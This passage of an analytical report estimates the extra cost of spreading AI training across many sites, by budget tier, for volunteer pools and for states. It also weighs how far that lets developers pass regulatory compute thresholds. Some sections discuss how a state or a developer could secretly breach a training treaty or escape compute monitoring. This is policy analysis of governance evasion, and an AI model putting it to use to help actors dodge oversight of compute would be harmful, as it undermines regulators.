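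Those figures for the link come from a vendor and don't include a price or a training result. Still, they suggest that a multiplier near 1 is available to companies much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Such a company would need enough chips to fill two data centres but would not have to own the buildings.

### $500 million to $5 billion

Second-rank AI companies are around the lower end of this range. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. By spring 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was over $25 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If the 10% ratio held then, the six firms were earning at least $2.5 billion a year, or more than $400 million each on average (own calculation). Revenue is only a rough guide to a training budget, because AI companies often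 spend more than they earn.

Anthropic was in this range a year earlier. Epoch AI puts its 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion, based on reporting by The Information. That total covers experiments as well as finished models, so no single run cost that much. Rahman's largest run would cost $3.8 billion. A company would therefore have to spend nearly as much to pass 10^26 FLOP on small sites, after efficiency losses, as a leading developer spent on all its training in 2025.

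A company with that much money can use several large sites, where the multiplier is about 1.1. Matching a colocated run of 10^26 FLOP would then cost around $10 million extra instead of $3.7 billion (own calculation).

### The largest developers

Actors with budgets above $5 billion can easily fund a dispersed run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI. Both sums include the cost of serving users. The largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI was on track to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

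Rahman's $3.8 billion run would cost less than 8% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget (own calculation). OpenAI could absorb that penalty, but it would get a much worse model than it can already train.

These companies spread training across sites to get more power than one site can supply. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect them across regions. Dedicated fibre keeps these companies' multiplier near 1.

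The table compares the budget groups. Each run size assumes that an actor spends the most its group allows on one run, and gives the colocated compute that would produce an equally good model. The small-site figures for the middle three groups come from the nearest runs that Rahman modelled, which cost $31 million, $441 million and $3.8 billion.

| Budget | Typical actors | Dispersal open to them | Cost multiplier | Largest run in one cluster | Largest run on small sites |
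|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1M | Individuals, small groups | Joining a pool | 1 alone, at least 1.2 in a pool | 10^24 | 8 × 10^23, on one site |
| $1M–$30M | Universities, small firms | Small sites | 1.3–5 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| $30M–$500M | Funded start-ups | Small sites, or two linked clusters | 5–36, or about 1.1 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| $500M–$5B | Second-rank AI companies | Several large sites | About 1.1 | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 |
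| Above $5B | Largest developers | Large sites on their own fibre | 1.05–1.1 | Above 5 × 10^27 | No estimate |

The figures are this report's own calculations. The run sizes are upper limits, because Arcee's $20 million bought a fifteenth of what these prices imply and no company puts its whole budget into a single run. The comparison between the last two columns is more reliable than either column alone.

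### Does the penalty fall hardest on small actors?

On small sites, the richest actors face the largest penalty. In one cluster, raising the budget from $31 million to $3.8 billion would multiply compute by about 120. On small sites, the same increase multiplies the compute that one cluster would need for an equally good run by only 3.3, from 6.4 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 (own calculation). Most of the extra money goes to over-training, idle chips and replicas that add little. A group with $1.6 million loses only about a quarter of what its money would buy in one cluster.

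Rich actors can protect themselves by choosing large sites. Kryś and colleagues add that the biggest companies can quickly adopt any method that improves dispersed training. They also say that fast chip memory, often nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, gives an advantage to anyone with more money. So the claim that small actors suffer most is partly right. They have fewer ways to avoid the steep multipliers, but they also tend to attempt smaller runs, for which the multipliers are low.

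A company that links five large data centres incurs only a small penalty because each site is large. The drawback for an actor who wants privacy is that large sites are visible, and so are the companies that own them. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that governments could follow the chip purchases of the few companies involved, and that cloud providers already collect data on their customers' use of chips and networks.

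Most actors in the excluded band can avoid dispersing their training. A start-up with $90 million, for example, can rent a cluster. The penalty is a barrier only for actors that can't use a cluster, such as a volunteer community with chips in many homes and offices, or a developer that the law forbids from training at that scale.

### What would a state gain by paying?

A government can usually protect an ordinary cluster on its own territory. The European Union already has publicly funded computers that can handle large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights on these shared machines. Specialists had considered this unfeasible, partly because of the connections between chips.

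Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The largest data centres of late 2025 had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If Colossus 2 is at least that large, Horinger has the equivalent of at least 21,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in about four and a half months (own calculation at 4 × 10^14 per second for each H100). A research group in another country could estimate the site's capacity, but that wouldn't prevent Huawei from using it.

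For a state in this position, small sites would cost billions of dollars more and produce a worse model. Spreading the chips over several places could protect a run against an attack or a power failure, but a few large sites with fast links would give much of that protection at a multiplier near 1. A state short of electricity could also use a few large, linked sites.

The main benefit of accepting the steeper penalty would be secrecy. That would be worth little to a state that had never agreed to limit its training, but a state that had signed a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and wanted to break it, would have a motive to pay. A state that feared a rival would bomb or sabotage any large AI site it found might also have one. Even then, money may not be the first obstacle, because the run would need engineers who understand these methods, and everyone involved would have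 to keep quiet, possibly for two years.

### How much computing could a pool gather?

Unlike the other actors' budgets, a pool's budget depends on how many people join. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute of the largest pooled projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest ordinary runs had grown about fivefold a year and were still some 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, pools would catch up around mid-2031.

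Growth has since slowed. Six months at the earlier rate would have raised the record from Consilience's 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP to about 1.3 × 10^24. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 (own calculation), and TAO Daily still treated it as the previous record-holder in June 2026. Six months is too short to show that the trend has ended, since a single large project could restore it.

Epoch AI's estimate for the most powerful active network also looks too high. Epoch puts Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 300 times less than a leading data centre. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken six days to train. Its reported timings imply about 81 days and 7 × 10^16 operations per second, which would make the gap between Templar and a leading data centre more than 4,000-fold (own calculations).

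At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, which gives one idea of how large a volunteer pool could become. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. This is twice the European Union's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known run.

A pool that size would produce a weaker model than a colocated run with the same total compute. It would take around 570 sites like Covenant-72B's to match Folding@home's speed. With that many replicas, Google's formula gives a compute multiplier of 4.6, and Rahman's model gives more than 6. The pool's model would be as good as one from a colocated run of 3 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about the scale of DeepSeek-V3 (own calculations, ignoring over-training).

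Even that assumes the volunteers bring data-centre chips. Folding@home's 280,000 graphics chips averaged about 8 × 10^12 operations per second each, a fiftieth of what an H100 achieves in training (own calculation). Most would have too little memory to hold a replica. Kryś and colleagues also warn that training is very different work from simulating proteins, so Folding@home's total doesn't translate directly into training capacity.

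Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison, because its participants expect to earn money. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, based on an investor report's figure of $30 million per unit of Bitcoin computing power. That equipment can't train AI models, but $30 billion would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could perform 3 × 10^27 operations, six times as many as training Grok 4 took.

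The same sum would buy about 33,000 small sites at $0.9 million each. Google's formula gives a multiplier of 12 for that many sites, so training across them would match a colocated run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or half of Grok 4's training compute (own calculation). This estimate is generous, since it ignores over-training and waiting, and extends the formula to thousands of times more replicas than Google tested.

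The world has no shortage of chips. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with less than 2% of them in any one data centre. One per cent of that stock, working for 100 days, could perform 5.4 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than were used to train Grok 4. But owners who contributed those chips instead of renting them out at $2 to $3 an hour each would give up between $750 million and $1.1 billion (own calculations). SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40% and that cloud companies were seeing a surge in demand for chips. A surplus like the one that appeared in late November makes it cheaper for owners to contribute, but someone still has to pay for electricity and other costs.

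A pool with a constant share of the world's chips would also fall behind. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, while the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year. A pool would have to double its share every year to keep the gap from widening (own calculation).

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that pooled runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current rate of growth could therefore last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8. Pools would have to grow about 14 million-fold to catch up with the largest runs in five and a half years (own calculations). If Epoch AI's limits are right, the pools' rapid growth would end long before they caught up, so its doubts about this decade are better founded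 than its summary suggests.

### Why Epoch AI and Rahman reach different conclusions

Epoch AI thinks pooled projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as the largest developers this decade. It expects those developers to avoid training over the internet, since they can build more efficient data centres. Clark (2025), who writes the newsletter Import AI, expects decentralised training to have a larger effect and argues that it will change the political economy of advanced AI. He predicted that a model with 70 to 100 billion weights would be trained in a dispersed run by December 2025. Covenant-72B arrived only about three months late, though the number of weights in a model is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

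Rahman concludes that a determined developer could pass every existing or proposed compute threshold. He calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" today but thinks developers might pay it if regulation held them back.

The two conclusions are mostly compatible. Epoch AI compares pools with a frontier that moves every year, while Rahman compares dispersed runs with fixed thresholds in laws and proposals. A pool as large as Folding@home would exceed the European threshold and still be far behind the leading companies.

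Rahman's own figures don't support his claim that dispersed training can produce models as capable as current frontier models. After the adjustment for over-training, his most expensive run is equivalent to a colocated run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about a twenty-fourth of its estimate for Grok 4 (own calculation). Newer training methods would make the model better than GPT-4, but the leading companies have those methods too. Rahman considers his adjustment too pessimistic for mild over-training, but this run trains on 51 times the optimal amount of data.

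In practice, Epoch AI and Rahman disagree about who would pay. Epoch AI considers small companies and volunteers, who have a motive to pool their chips but little money. Rahman assumes a well-funded developer who wants to escape a rule. Existing laws give that developer little reason to do so, because they impose duties on large models but don't ban them. California's penalties reach $1 million for a violation, while dispersing a 10^26 FLOP run over small sites would add about $3.7 billion to its cost. In Europe, dispersing a 10^25 FLOP run would add about $21 million (own calculations), and a company could probably meet its obligations for less.

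A ban would change that, because developers could not train a larger model by filing reports and passing evaluations. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Dispersing a run of that size costs only about $300,000 more than using one cluster (own calculation). The strictest proposal would therefore give developers the strongest motive to disperse their training at the scale where the extra cost is least likely to deter them.
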